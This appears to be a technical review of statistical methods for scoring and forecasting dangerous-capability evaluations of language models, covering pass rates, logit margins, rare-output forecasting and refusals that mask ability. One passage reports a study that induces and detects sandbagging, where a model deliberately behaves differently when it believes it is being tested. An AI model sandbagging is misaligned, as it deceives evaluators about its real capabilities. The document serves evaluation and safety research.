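Averaging over many questions doesn't solve this, because the shifts between wrong options don't cancel out. Larger models tend to put more probability on both the correct and the wrong options. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting each wrong option separately for each question, though they haven't shown that this works.

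They didn't test the logit margin, which is probably harder to forecast than the correct answer's log-probability because it also depends on the highest-scoring wrong option.

### Sampling until a success

Another approach is to keep the pass-or-fail score but measure the success rate much more finely. Hu and colleagues do this with PassUntil. For each task, they sample answers until r have passed, then estimate the success rate as r/K, where K is the total number of attempts. They set r to 1 or 2 and stop after about 100,000 attempts. This lets them detect very low success rates on hard tasks without using many attempts on easy ones.

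The estimate is too high on average when r is small. With r = 1 and a true success rate of 1 in 10,000, it averages about 9 in 10,000, because an early success gives a very large ratio. An evaluator can avoid this bias by setting r to at least 2 and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used the models' success rates to predict those of a model with 2.4 billion. In their best-known result, they predicted a pass rate of 5.987% on a set of programming problems, and the model scored 5.990%. That is a relative error of only 0.05%, but their three other predictions by the same method were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. The larger model was also only 1.6 times the size of the biggest model used to predict its performance.

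The predictions assume that the success rate follows e^(−cN^(−α)), where c and α are positive constants for each task. This has the same shape as the 2023 formula for a fully correct answer. In a separate group of eight tasks that require learning unusual patterns from examples, success rates on five rose faster than this formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts.

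The need to get many steps right can't explain the faster growth. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula, the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. They suggest that a model may have several internal mechanisms for the same task, and that one that improves faster with size eventually takes over. A curve based on two mechanisms fits their data better, but it also has more adjustable numbers, and they call their own test superficial. Whatever the cause, forecasts from small models would be too low on tasks with this faster growth.

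PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds about a quarter of the time. It suits hacking tasks better, but these are expensive to repeat. At the $3.81 per run that Irregular reported for its cryptographic challenge, 100,000 attempts at a single task would cost about $381,000.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Very low success rates can also help a developer forecast what one model will do when many people use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a developer may test a few hundred or a few thousand queries, while users of a released model send billions. A model that never gives dangerous instructions in testing might therefore still do so after release.

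Their method uses the elicitation probability of each query, which is the chance that a single sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. It works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of queries, typically 100 to 1,000, that resemble the ones the model will get after release.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities.
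3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which has no lowest or highest value.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, read off the highest score it predicts, and convert that score back to a probability.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 queries the tenth-highest score is −2.0 and the highest is −1.5. These correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 0.06% and 1.1%. A line through the two points rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in queries, so the highest score among 100,000 queries should be about −0.5, a probability of 19%. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics which shows that the highest values from many different distributions become rarer in a similar way.

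Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast three quantities and compared the forecast errors with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the top ten.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, in powers of ten | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
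| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, forecast from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This is an advantage because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

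Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same answer. In a smaller test that sampled full answers and searched them for a keyword, forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten. Forecasts of whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50% were right 75% of the time.

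The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who change their approach after each refusal would break that assumption, and Jones and colleagues didn't test such attackers. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six. The line depends on only ten queries, so a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast.

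The forecasts apply to one finished model, so they don't predict what a larger model will be able to do. Many also concern how often a model trained to refuse will answer anyway, rather than whether it has enough information to help.

### How much warning a smooth score can give

All-or-nothing scores and small tests can hide real progress, and this part of the 2023 argument has held up best. A model with a 0% pass rate may be improving steadily, and an evaluator can often detect this by giving partial credit or running many more attempts. For tasks that need a long series of correct steps, such as many hacking tasks, these methods could give a developer some warning before the pass rate rises.

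The stronger claim, that a smooth score makes the arrival of a capability predictable, hasn't held up as a general rule. Some abilities stay at chance under smooth scores too, and others improve faster than a curve fitted to smaller models predicts. **A rising smooth score is therefore a good reason to test more closely and prepare safeguards, but a flat one is weak evidence that the next model will be safe.**

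## Can a bounded score hide effects that offset each other?

A summary score can also stay flat because of offsetting effects, which are changes in opposite directions that cancel out. For example, more training might make a model better at writing exploit code but worse at navigating a network, so that it still completes 40% of the hacking tasks in a test.

A bounded score can hide effects that offset each other, but its bounds are only sometimes the cause, so whether an unbounded score helps depends on the cause.

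| What happens | Does an unbounded score help? |
|---|---|
| A score at its limit can move in only one direction | Yes, if the evaluator has it for each item |
| Equal changes look smaller near a limit | Partly, because someone still has to choose the right scale |
| Gains on some items cancel losses on others | No, if the evaluator averages it over all items |
| Two causes, such as ability and refusals, cancel within one score | No, the evaluator has to measure each cause separately |

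The ideal evidence would come from scoring dangerous-capability tasks with both pass rates and logit margins, and checking how often the two give different results for the same change. Most of the evidence below comes from research in related areas, including model internals, compressed models and human memory.

### A limit that cuts off one direction

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports this problem in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on a normal prompt and an altered one, then copies the output of one internal component from the first run into the second. The resulting change in the answer shows how much that component helps or hurts.

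The prompts were sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". In the altered version Mary gives the book, so "John" becomes the right answer and the average probability of "Mary" is only 0.03. Earlier research had found two attention heads (components that move information between words) that lower the probability of the correct name. Copying the output of one of these heads into the altered run should lower the probability of "Mary" further. But a probability can't go below 0, so no component could score lower than −0.03.

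Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average for all heads. For harmful heads, this put the cutoff at −0.027, so a head had to reduce the probability from 3% to below 0.3%. One of the two harmful heads did, but the other, head 11.10, scored −0.022 and was missed. Zhang and Nanda detected both when they used the logit difference instead of the probability.

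The missed effect wasn't small. A fall from 0.03 to 0.008 divides the odds by about 3.8, and the same change in odds would take a probability of 50% down to 21%. (This treats the average probability as if it came from a single prompt.)

Whether the probability score detected the two heads depended on the starting probability. When Zhang and Nanda replaced every name with an unrelated one, the original name's probability fell to 0.0005. The probability score missed both heads, while the logit difference could still detect them. When they instead added random noise to a name's internal representation, the probability stayed at 0.13 and the probability score detected both heads. But the noise also made a normally helpful head look harmful. They generally recommend the logit difference over probability.

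A bounded score can also hide the effect of a developer's attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. If the model passed 0 of 50 hard tasks beforehand, it will pass 0 of 50 afterwards whether or not the removal worked.

A limit can also hide one of two offsetting effects. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of five tasks and a 1% chance of passing each of five harder ones. Further training adds 1 to the log-odds on the first five and subtracts 1 on the others. The average log-odds doesn't change, but the expected pass rate rises from 25.5% to 36.7%, because the easier tasks rise to 73% while the harder ones fall only to 0.4%. An evaluator would see a clear improvement and no sign that the model had become worse at the harder tasks.

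An attacker who wants tasks completed today would care about the improvement. The loss matters more for forecasting, because it suggests that the training won't help later models with the harder tasks.

An unbounded score helps here only if it contains information from below the limit. Logit margins on individual questions contain that information, but the log-odds of the pass rate doesn't.

### Equal effects that look unequal

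A bound can affect scores that haven't reached it. Suppose a developer gives the same extra training to two models, one that passes 50% of tasks and one that passes 95%, and each gains 1 in log-odds. The weaker model's pass rate rises much more, because the curve relating log-odds to pass rate is S-shaped.

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the size of one effect seems to depend on something else. Here, the training seems to help weak models more than strong ones. On the log-odds scale, the effect is the same for both, and on another reasonable scale, strong models gain more.

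| Scale | Gain for the model starting at 50% | Gain for the model starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 23.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Log-odds | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chance of passing ten such tasks in a row | 4.3 points | 22.7 points |

The last row assumes that the tasks are independent. The stronger model's chance of passing all ten rises from 60% to 83%, while the weaker one's rises from 0.1% to 4.4%. If an attack requires ten steps to go right, the stronger model's 3-point gain is much more worrying than the weaker model's 23-point gain.

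Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. The share of correct answers falls faster in one condition. To conclude that people forget faster in that condition, a researcher would need to know how the quality of a memory translates into the probability of a correct answer.

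Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship, all of which fitted the same data. Two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it, and one reversed it, so that people forgot faster in the other condition.

With an S-shaped curve, only crossover interactions, in which the order of the results reverses, support a firm conclusion. For example, training might raise one model's pass rate and lower another's. Any scale that keeps scores in the same order preserves this pattern. Researchers call other interactions removable because a change of scale can make them disappear. Garcia Marques (2014) extends Loftus's argument and shows that the problem isn't limited to curved relationships between a score and the quantity it measures.

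Equal percentage-point gains can also hide a difference in how much training helped two models. If one model improves from 50% to 60% and another from 85% to 95%, both gain 10 points, but the first gains 0.41 in log-odds and the second 1.21, about three times as much.

There is an exception when both models score above 50%. If the one that started higher also gains more percentage points, it must have gained more in log-odds as well, because the S-shaped curve only gets flatter above 50%. Loftus shows that this holds for any curve that flattens as it rises.

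The choice of scale has changed conclusions in research on language models. In a second experiment, Zhang and Nanda studied where GPT-2 XL processes the subject of a factual sentence. When they added noise to the subject, its last token had 1.74 times as much weight as its middle tokens on the probability score, but only 0.77 times as much on the logit difference. The S-shaped curve may not fully explain this, because the logit difference also depends on the logit of a wrong answer.

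Log-odds, an unbounded score, removes the squeezing caused by the S-shaped curve, but it isn't necessarily the right scale for every decision. Before comparing how much two models gained, an evaluator should decide which quantity matters for the threat, such as the chance of completing a ten-step attack.

### Gains and losses that cancel across items

A pass rate can stay the same while the model passes a different set of items. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found this in models after quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. They compared models quantized with six different methods to the originals on seven benchmarks.

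Accuracy changed by 0 to 2%. But with every method except the most precise one, many individual answers, up to 13.6%, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips. They don't count changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the number of flips on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 43%. Deleting a model's last few layers also changed accuracy little but steadily increased the number of flips.

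Gains and losses nearly balance even though a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong options, while a wrong answer has only one way to become right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the gap in probability between a model's two highest-ranked options. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so small disturbances change wrong answers much more often.

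With one 4-bit method, 5.0% of that model's right answers changed and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Suppose it had started with 600 right answers out of 1,000:

- About 30 of the 600 right answers become wrong.
- About 53 of the 400 wrong answers change. If 40% of those land on the right option, 21 become right. (Dutta and colleagues say that the share is usually somewhat above a third.)
- Accuracy falls from 60.0% to 59.1%, although 51 answers have flipped.

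These models were from 2023, and the larger ones usually had fewer flips, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The explanation should still hold wherever a model is less confident in its wrong answers.

Flips can indicate real damage. On a conversation test graded by GPT-4, the compressed models with many flips gave significantly worse answers than the originals. A later paper, *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), cites evidence that quantization can destroy a model's safety training while leaving the usual scores effectively unchanged. So a developer that tests one version of a model and releases a compressed one can't assume the two behave alike just because their accuracy is equal.

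### Averages of unbounded scores

An average of an unbounded score can hide offsetting effects just as a pass rate can. Dutta and colleagues found the same cancellation in perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and has no upper limit. Compression made some tokens more probable and others less probable, in a pattern that looked like random noise centred on zero. Such noise leaves perplexity unchanged, however large the noise is. Dutta and colleagues aren't sure that noise of this kind describes compression accurately, but they think it is a good analogy.

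**The cancellation comes from averaging changes in opposite directions, so it affects unbounded scores as much as bounded ones.**

Logit margins are no exception. Suppose a model takes a ten-item test before and after further training:

| Items | Margin before | Margin after | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 items | −0.5 | +0.5 | Fail | Pass |
| 6 items | +6.0 | +3.0 | Pass | Pass |
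| All 10 items | Mean 3.4 | Mean 2.0 | 60% | 100% |

The mean margin falls by about 40% just as the model starts to pass every item. An evaluator who saw only the mean margin would think the model had become less capable. If the six easier items had fallen to 5.33 instead of 3, the mean would have stayed at 3.4.

The pass rate is the better summary if the decision depends on how many tasks the model completes. But it hides the smaller margins on the other six items, which might matter if small wording changes can turn those passes into failures. The ten individual margins show both changes.

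The same problem arises in research on steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push the model towards some behaviour, such as preferring immediate rewards. The usual score is the average change in the logit difference between the answer that matches the behaviour and the one that doesn't. Steering often works on average but has no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts.

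Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, therefore also measures the share of prompts on which the logit difference moves the wrong way. If the logit difference rises by 1 on 80 prompts and falls by 2 on the other 20, the average change is +0.4, which looks like a modest success. But the method is unreliable, because it moves the logit difference the wrong way on 20% of prompts.

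Prompts that don't respond to steering are a separate problem. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful shift in logit difference at normal steering strengths. The paper calls these prompts "anti-steerable", but Braun uses the word for prompts that move the wrong way, so its share isn't comparable with Braun's.

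Some unbounded scores avoid this cancellation. KL divergence measures how far one model's probabilities are from another's, and it is never negative, so differences in opposite directions add up instead of canceling. On MMLU, ranking Dutta and colleagues' compressed models by KL divergence gave almost the same order as ranking them by number of flips (a rank correlation of 0.98). But KL divergence doesn't show which of two models is more dangerous.

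### Models with matching ability estimates

Ability estimates can also hide differences between items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated abilities for a large group of models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,067 items in total. Most of these test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it answers harmless ones or avoids falsehoods. They measure behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities, but the statistics work the same way.

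Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all 8,911 possible pairs among 134 of the models. A 40-item ability test distinguished the two models on at least one benchmark in 99.5% of pairs. In the other 41 pairs, it didn't distinguish them on any benchmark, yet the two models still got different results on a median of 1,052 items, or 21% of the total.

Some of that disagreement is noise. A model can answer the same question differently each time, even on settings meant to remove randomness, and grading software can magnify small differences. When the researchers repeated some of their tests, models' results differed from their earlier ones on a median of 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on TruthfulQA. If the 25% applied to all 817 TruthfulQA items and the 2.8% to everything else, noise would account for about 320 of the 1,052 differences. This estimate is rough, but it leaves most of the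 differences unexplained.

The pattern of results can reveal what the ability estimate misses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models in a hidden instruction that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This imitates sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently during a test. The researchers then tried to detect it by comparing the model's ability estimate with an earlier one and by looking for improbable patterns, such as a model failing easy items while passing hard ones.

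When the instruction applied to every item, the ability estimate rose by a median of 1.69 units. The ability check caught 84% of these cases, but the pattern check caught only 35%. When the instruction applied only to the model's weakest category of requests, or only when a trigger phrase appeared, the estimate rose by 0.24 to 0.35 units. The pattern check caught 90% and 97% of those cases, while wrongly flagging 10% of normal models. These rates come from about 30 runs of each type. A model trained to sandbag might be harder to catch than one following an instruction.

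Scores on whole benchmarks can also offset each other. Two of the eight benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, reward a model for refusing harmful requests. A third, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on the first two tended to do badly on the third, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. If a model starts refusing more requests of every kind, its first two scores go up and the third goes down, so the average hides part of the change.

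Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that all three scores would rise as a model became stricter about refusing requests. A 25-item test then reproduced the full ranking of models with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. But the new average measures strictness rather than safety, since it also rises when a model refuses harmless requests. If the scores are reported separately, no one has to decide how much one kind of mistake should offset another.

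### Reporting changes item by item

Evaluators can reveal cancellation across items by reporting each item's result. For a pass-or-fail test, an evaluator comparing two models can give four counts: items that both pass, items that both fail, items that only the new model passes, and items that only the old one passes.

Suppose that, on a 200-item test, the new model passes 14 items the old model failed and fails 10 the old model passed. The pass rate rises by 2 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about √(14 + 10)/200, or 2.4 points, so the rise could easily be chance. But 24 results changed, or 12% of the test, and the evaluator should check whether that is more than repeated runs of the same model would produce. If two runs of the same model usually differ on 2.8% of items, about 6 changes would be normal and 24 would be worth investigating, but if they usually differ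 on 25%, about 50 would be normal.

The evaluator should also read the gained and lost items, because they may not be equally dangerous. If a model loses ten textbook questions and gains ten about a step that usually stops amateurs from making a pathogen, its pass rate stays the same, but the risk has probably gone up.

### Refusals that hide ability

Effects can also cancel within a single item, so even item-by-item results don't separate them. The most common case in dangerous-capability evaluations is probably refusal. Many models decline some dangerous requests, and a test that checks only whether answers are correct will record a refusal as a failure.

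Suppose one model can do 60% of the tasks and refuses 10% of requests, while another can do 90% and refuses 40%. If refusals are equally common on tasks that the model can and can't do, the pass rates are:

0.60 × 0.90 = 54%

0.90 × 0.60 = 54%

The second model is much more capable, and an attacker who found a way around its refusals would get far more help from it. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't distinguish the models, because both get 0.16. An ability estimate wouldn't distinguish them either, because it uses the same passes and failures.

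Counting refusals lets an evaluator bound the model's unrestricted pass rate. If a model passes 54% of tasks and refuses 10%, its unrestricted pass rate must be between 54% and 64%, depending on how many of the refused tasks it could have done. For the model that refuses 40%, the range is 54% to 94%. An evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous capability should use the top of the range, or test a version of the model without refusal training.

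Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, go further and measure three stages of misuse separately. They tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology:

- **Knowledge** is an ability estimate based on 3,773 four-option questions.
- **Defence** is a rating from 0 to 100 of how well the model resists an automated attacker. The test uses 298 scenarios with five rounds each, and the attacker adapts to the model's replies.
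- **Harm** combines two numbers from 200 open-ended questions: the share that the model doesn't answer, and the average severity (also from 0 to 100) of the answers it does give.

Knowledge and defence scores often diverged. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 differed by only 0.01 units in knowledge, but Claude scored 89.9 for defence and DeepSeek 60.2. In a small pilot on cybersecurity, three models all answered at least 98.7% of the knowledge questions correctly, so a developer that measured only knowledge would have found almost no difference between them, but their defence scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2.

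Jin and colleagues also calculate the expected harm per question, which is the share of questions answered multiplied by the average severity of the answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had almost the same expected harm, 69.6 and 69.0. GPT-3.5 answered every question, with an average severity of 69.6. DeepSeek withheld 10.5% of its answers, but the answers it gave were more severe, averaging 77.1. Expected harm alone doesn't show how much worse DeepSeek's output would be if it stopped withholding answers.

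The near-tie is uncertain. GPT-4o-mini, which graded the answers, scored responses from the GPT family 7.9 points higher than five other judges did on average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points higher for the other families. It also rated harm 18.4 points higher than human experts did. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores to rank models rather than to measure absolute risk, and small gaps between models mean little.

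Withheld answers can themselves have two causes. Some models refuse in words, while others return a blank reply, which Jin and colleagues attribute to a filter outside the model. Whether blank replies count as safe changes the ranking:

| Model | Questions withheld | Blank replies | Expected harm if blanks are safe | Expected harm if blanks count as answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.0% | 17.0% | 63.9 | 77.2 |
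| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 3.0% | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.5% | 8.0% | 69.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.6 | 69.6 |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest expected harm of these four models if blank replies count as safe, and the highest if they count as answers of average severity. The first figure measures harm from what users of the filtered service receive. The second is a rough guess at the harm without the filter, since nobody knows what the blocked answers would have contained. The second figure matters more if an attacker could get around the filter or steal the model.

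Even FUSE doesn't separate every effect. It scores a blank reply to a knowledge question as wrong, so a filter could make a model's knowledge score too low. This might partly explain why Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% in biology while the older Opus 4.5 scored 84.7%. The knowledge score is also a rather indirect measure of danger, because only 304 of the knowledge questions are about specific hazards and the rest cover background science.

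FUSE allows one direct comparison, because Jin and colleagues report both a bounded score (accuracy) and an unbounded one (ability) for the same questions. The two scores ranked the 12 models almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 in biology and 1.00 in chemistry. Measuring defence separately, however, revealed gaps of up to 39 points between models.

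## How far can logit margins be trusted?

Accuracy and ability estimates use only passes and failures. A logit margin, the gap between the correct answer's logit and the strongest wrong one's, also records how close a model came to answering differently. Margins are useful for comparing two versions of one model on questions with short answers. They are much less reliable for comparing different models, and even within one model they can mislead an evaluator who relies on them alone.

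### Changes that probabilities barely register

The main argument for margins is that they still change when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Shi (2026) relied on this property in *Rule vs. Consequence*, a study of how language models judge whether an action is acceptable. The probability of an "acceptable" answer was below 0.1 on 59% of the test questions, so Shi measured changes on a logarithmic scale. The score is the log of the total probability of four approving tokens, such as "Yes" and "acceptable", minus the log of the total probability of four disapproving tokens. It is similar to the logit margin but compares groups of tokens rather than single answers.

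On one group of 60 questions, adding a steering vector to the model's activations changed this score by 2.0 on average. If the eight tokens have nearly all the probability, a rise of 2.0 takes a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%, which would be easy to miss, but it takes 9% to 42%. A probability below 10% can therefore still be high enough to show a change, and the logarithmic scale helps most on questions where the probability is much lower.

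In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish successful from failed attempts to get harmful answers from a model by measuring a logit margin as the model wrote its answer. At each token, they averaged the ten highest logits from a list of tokens that suggest compliance and subtracted the same average for tokens that suggest refusal. They then averaged this margin over the whole answer.

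In a test of 60 attempts on one Llama model, the average margin had an AUC of 0.932, meaning that a randomly chosen successful attempt had a higher margin than a randomly chosen failed one about 93% of the time. Chance would give 50%. The overall size of the logits, used as a control, had an AUC of 0.441.

That control is easy to beat. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. It needs no word list, and it scored 0.898 on the same attempts. Few of the 60 attempts succeeded, so all of these figures are uncertain. Over 720 attempts on four models, the average margin had an AUC of 0.758, barely above the 0.748 that Park and colleagues got by searching the finished answers for refusal phrases.

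The difference between the average compliance and refusal logits worked better than either average alone. The two averages had a correlation of 0.979 because both followed the general level of the logits. In a large subset of the attempts, the difference had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for the refusal average and 0.518 for the compliance average.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a more theoretical reason to prefer logit differences. Each component of a language model adds its output to a running total, and the logits are roughly a linear function of that total. A component can therefore add 1 to a logit difference whatever the other components do, but its effect on a probability depends on what the probability already was. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree.

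### A margin can rise without the model improving

A logit margin is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, so it rises if the correct answer's logit increases or the wrong answer's decreases. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that damage to a model can lower the wrong answer's logit. If the model is confidently wrong, almost any disruption will lower the wrong answer's probability and raise the margin.

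The table shows an invented question that a model starts by getting wrong. Any remaining probability is on other tokens.

| | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of the strongest wrong answer | Margin | Log-probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.80 | −2.08 | −2.30 |
| After useful training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.92 |
| After damage | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | −3.91 |

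The margin rises by the same amount in both cases, although the damaged model is less likely than before to give the correct answer.

This could matter when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. If the procedure damages the model in general, margins will tend to move towards zero, falling on questions the model used to get right and rising on those it used to get wrong. The average margin could therefore stay about the same.

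The remedy is to check each answer separately, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend. In the table, the log-probability of the correct answer distinguishes useful training from damage. But it shouldn't replace the margin, because it barely changes once the correct answer is much more likely than the alternatives. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating many measures, since this takes very little computation compared with running the model.

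### Logit scales differ between models

Suppose that a model's logits for four options are 3, 1, 0 and 0, and that the first option is correct. The margin is 2. If a second model has logits of 6, 2, 0 and 0, its margin is 4. The same happens on every question if all of the second model's logits are twice the first model's:

2 × (correct logit) − 2 × (strongest wrong logit) = 2 × margin

Doubling the logits keeps the options in the same order, so the two models give identical greedy answers and have identical accuracy. Their average margins differ by a factor of two, but this is not evidence of a difference in knowledge.

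The second model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98 rather than 0.81, so it answers correctly more often when it samples its answers instead of always choosing the top one. But a user can remove this difference with the temperature setting, which divides all logits by a chosen number before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the second model behaves exactly like the first.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied how three families of models answer multiple-choice questions. They report probabilities alongside logits, partly because logit scales often differ between models. They also found that the differences between the logits of the answer letters keep growing during training. A later version of a model can therefore have larger margins without answering more questions correctly. Fine-tuning is further training, so it may well change the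 scale too.

Park and colleagues make the same point about their own margin, and their figures illustrate it. Under one type of attack, 18.3% of attempts on a Gemma model succeeded, compared with 40.0% on a Qwen model. Yet the average margin, where a higher value suggests more compliance, was +0.47 for Gemma and −0.12 for Qwen. Scale may not be the only cause, since their word lists also seemed to suit Qwen less well than the other models.

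Logit margins are better for comparing conditions within one model than for comparing different models, whose logit scales may differ. Even within one model, an evaluator should check that the two conditions have similar logit scales, especially if the model was fine-tuned between them. A change of scale does not affect the sign of each margin or the ranking of a model's questions by margin.

Another option is to express a margin relative to two reference values from the same model:

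relative position = (margin − reference 1) / (reference 2 − reference 1)

Doubling all the logits doubles the top and bottom of this fraction, so the result doesn't change. Park and colleagues used two references for each model, its average margin on harmful requests and its average margin on harmless requests in the same format.

The method is unreliable when the two references are close together. In one of the 24 pairs of references, the gap was only 0.06. Recalculating the first reference from failed attacks alone changed the relative position for that pair from −0.18 to −3.10. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could try very easy questions as one reference and unanswerable ones as the other, but would need to test whether this works.

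### The first token and the written answer

Evaluators usually calculate the margin on a multiple-choice question from the logits for the first token of the model's answer. But a model trained for conversation may start with "Sure" or a refusal, and the letter with the highest logit at that point may not be the answer it eventually gives.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written answer, for six models. A trained classifier identified the choice in the written answer. The table shows their results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

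| Model | Questions where the two disagree | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

For the smallest Llama model, about half of the first-token margins describe an answer the model doesn't give. The mismatch is easy to overlook in other models because the errors offset each other. With Mistral 7B v0.1, the first token and the written answer disagree on 15.1% of questions, but their accuracies differ by only 0.8 points. An evaluator who compared only the accuracies would probably conclude that the first token was a good substitute for the written answer.

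First-token and written answers disagreed even more often on survey questions about public issues. The rate was 66.2% for the smallest Llama model, partly because it often refused to answer. Telling models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement for most of them but didn't remove it. Giving an example of the right format sometimes increased it. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama model, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

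*Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, found that written answers were also more robust to changes in the prompt than answers read from the logits. It reports similar robustness for models on which the two methods agree, but it tested only one such model.

Sometimes the first token contains information that the written answer doesn't. The smallest Llama model refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so its written answers failed completely. The first-token method still recorded a choice of letter and got much better results. A dangerous-capability evaluation could use this method to look for knowledge behind refusals, but the evaluator would need to confirm any knowledge it finds in another way, such as by testing a version of the model without refusal training.

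These models are now old, and the larger Llama models had less mismatch, so the percentages may not apply to current models. Reasoning models pose a more basic problem because they work through a question before answering, so their first token is the start of that work, not an answer. An evaluator can instead calculate the margin at the token where the model states its final letter. But by then the model has usually written out its conclusion, so the margin may mostly show how clearly the reasoning pointed to that letter. Another attempt at the same question could reach a different letter with an equally large margin.

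For models that answer directly, the evaluator can compare first tokens with written answers and report how often they disagree. If they disagree on more than a few percent of questions, the evaluator should calculate the pass rate from the written answers, and the margins are worth reporting only for questions where the two agree.

### Access to logits

Developers can read their own models' logits, and anyone can read those of an open model. Outside evaluators of closed models see only what the provider's interface returns, which may be the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens or just the text.

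A short list of log-probabilities is often enough to calculate the margin on a multiple-choice question. If the list includes the correct letter and at least one wrong letter, the evaluator can get the exact margin by subtracting the strongest wrong letter's log-probability from the correct letter's. If the correct letter is missing, the list still puts an upper limit on the margin. Suppose an interface returns the 20 most likely tokens, the strongest wrong letter has a log-probability of −0.1, and the 20th token has −9.0. The correct letter can't be above −9.0, so the margin is at most −8.9. The evaluator then knows that the model is confidently wrong, but can't tell whether a newer version is closer to the right answer if the correct letter is still missing from its list.

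Measures that use many tokens need much more access. Park and colleagues simulated an interface that returns only the top 20 tokens, which they consider typical. Only about 2% to 3% of the tokens on their lists appeared in the top 20. The margin calculated from those tokens was almost uncorrelated with the full margin (correlations between −0.12 and −0.01). Even with the top 200 tokens, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.47.

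Some interfaces let users add a fixed amount to the logit of a chosen token. In principle, an evaluator could use this to lift a missing answer into the visible list, then subtract the added amount from the margin. Park and colleagues suggest this approach for future work but didn't test it.

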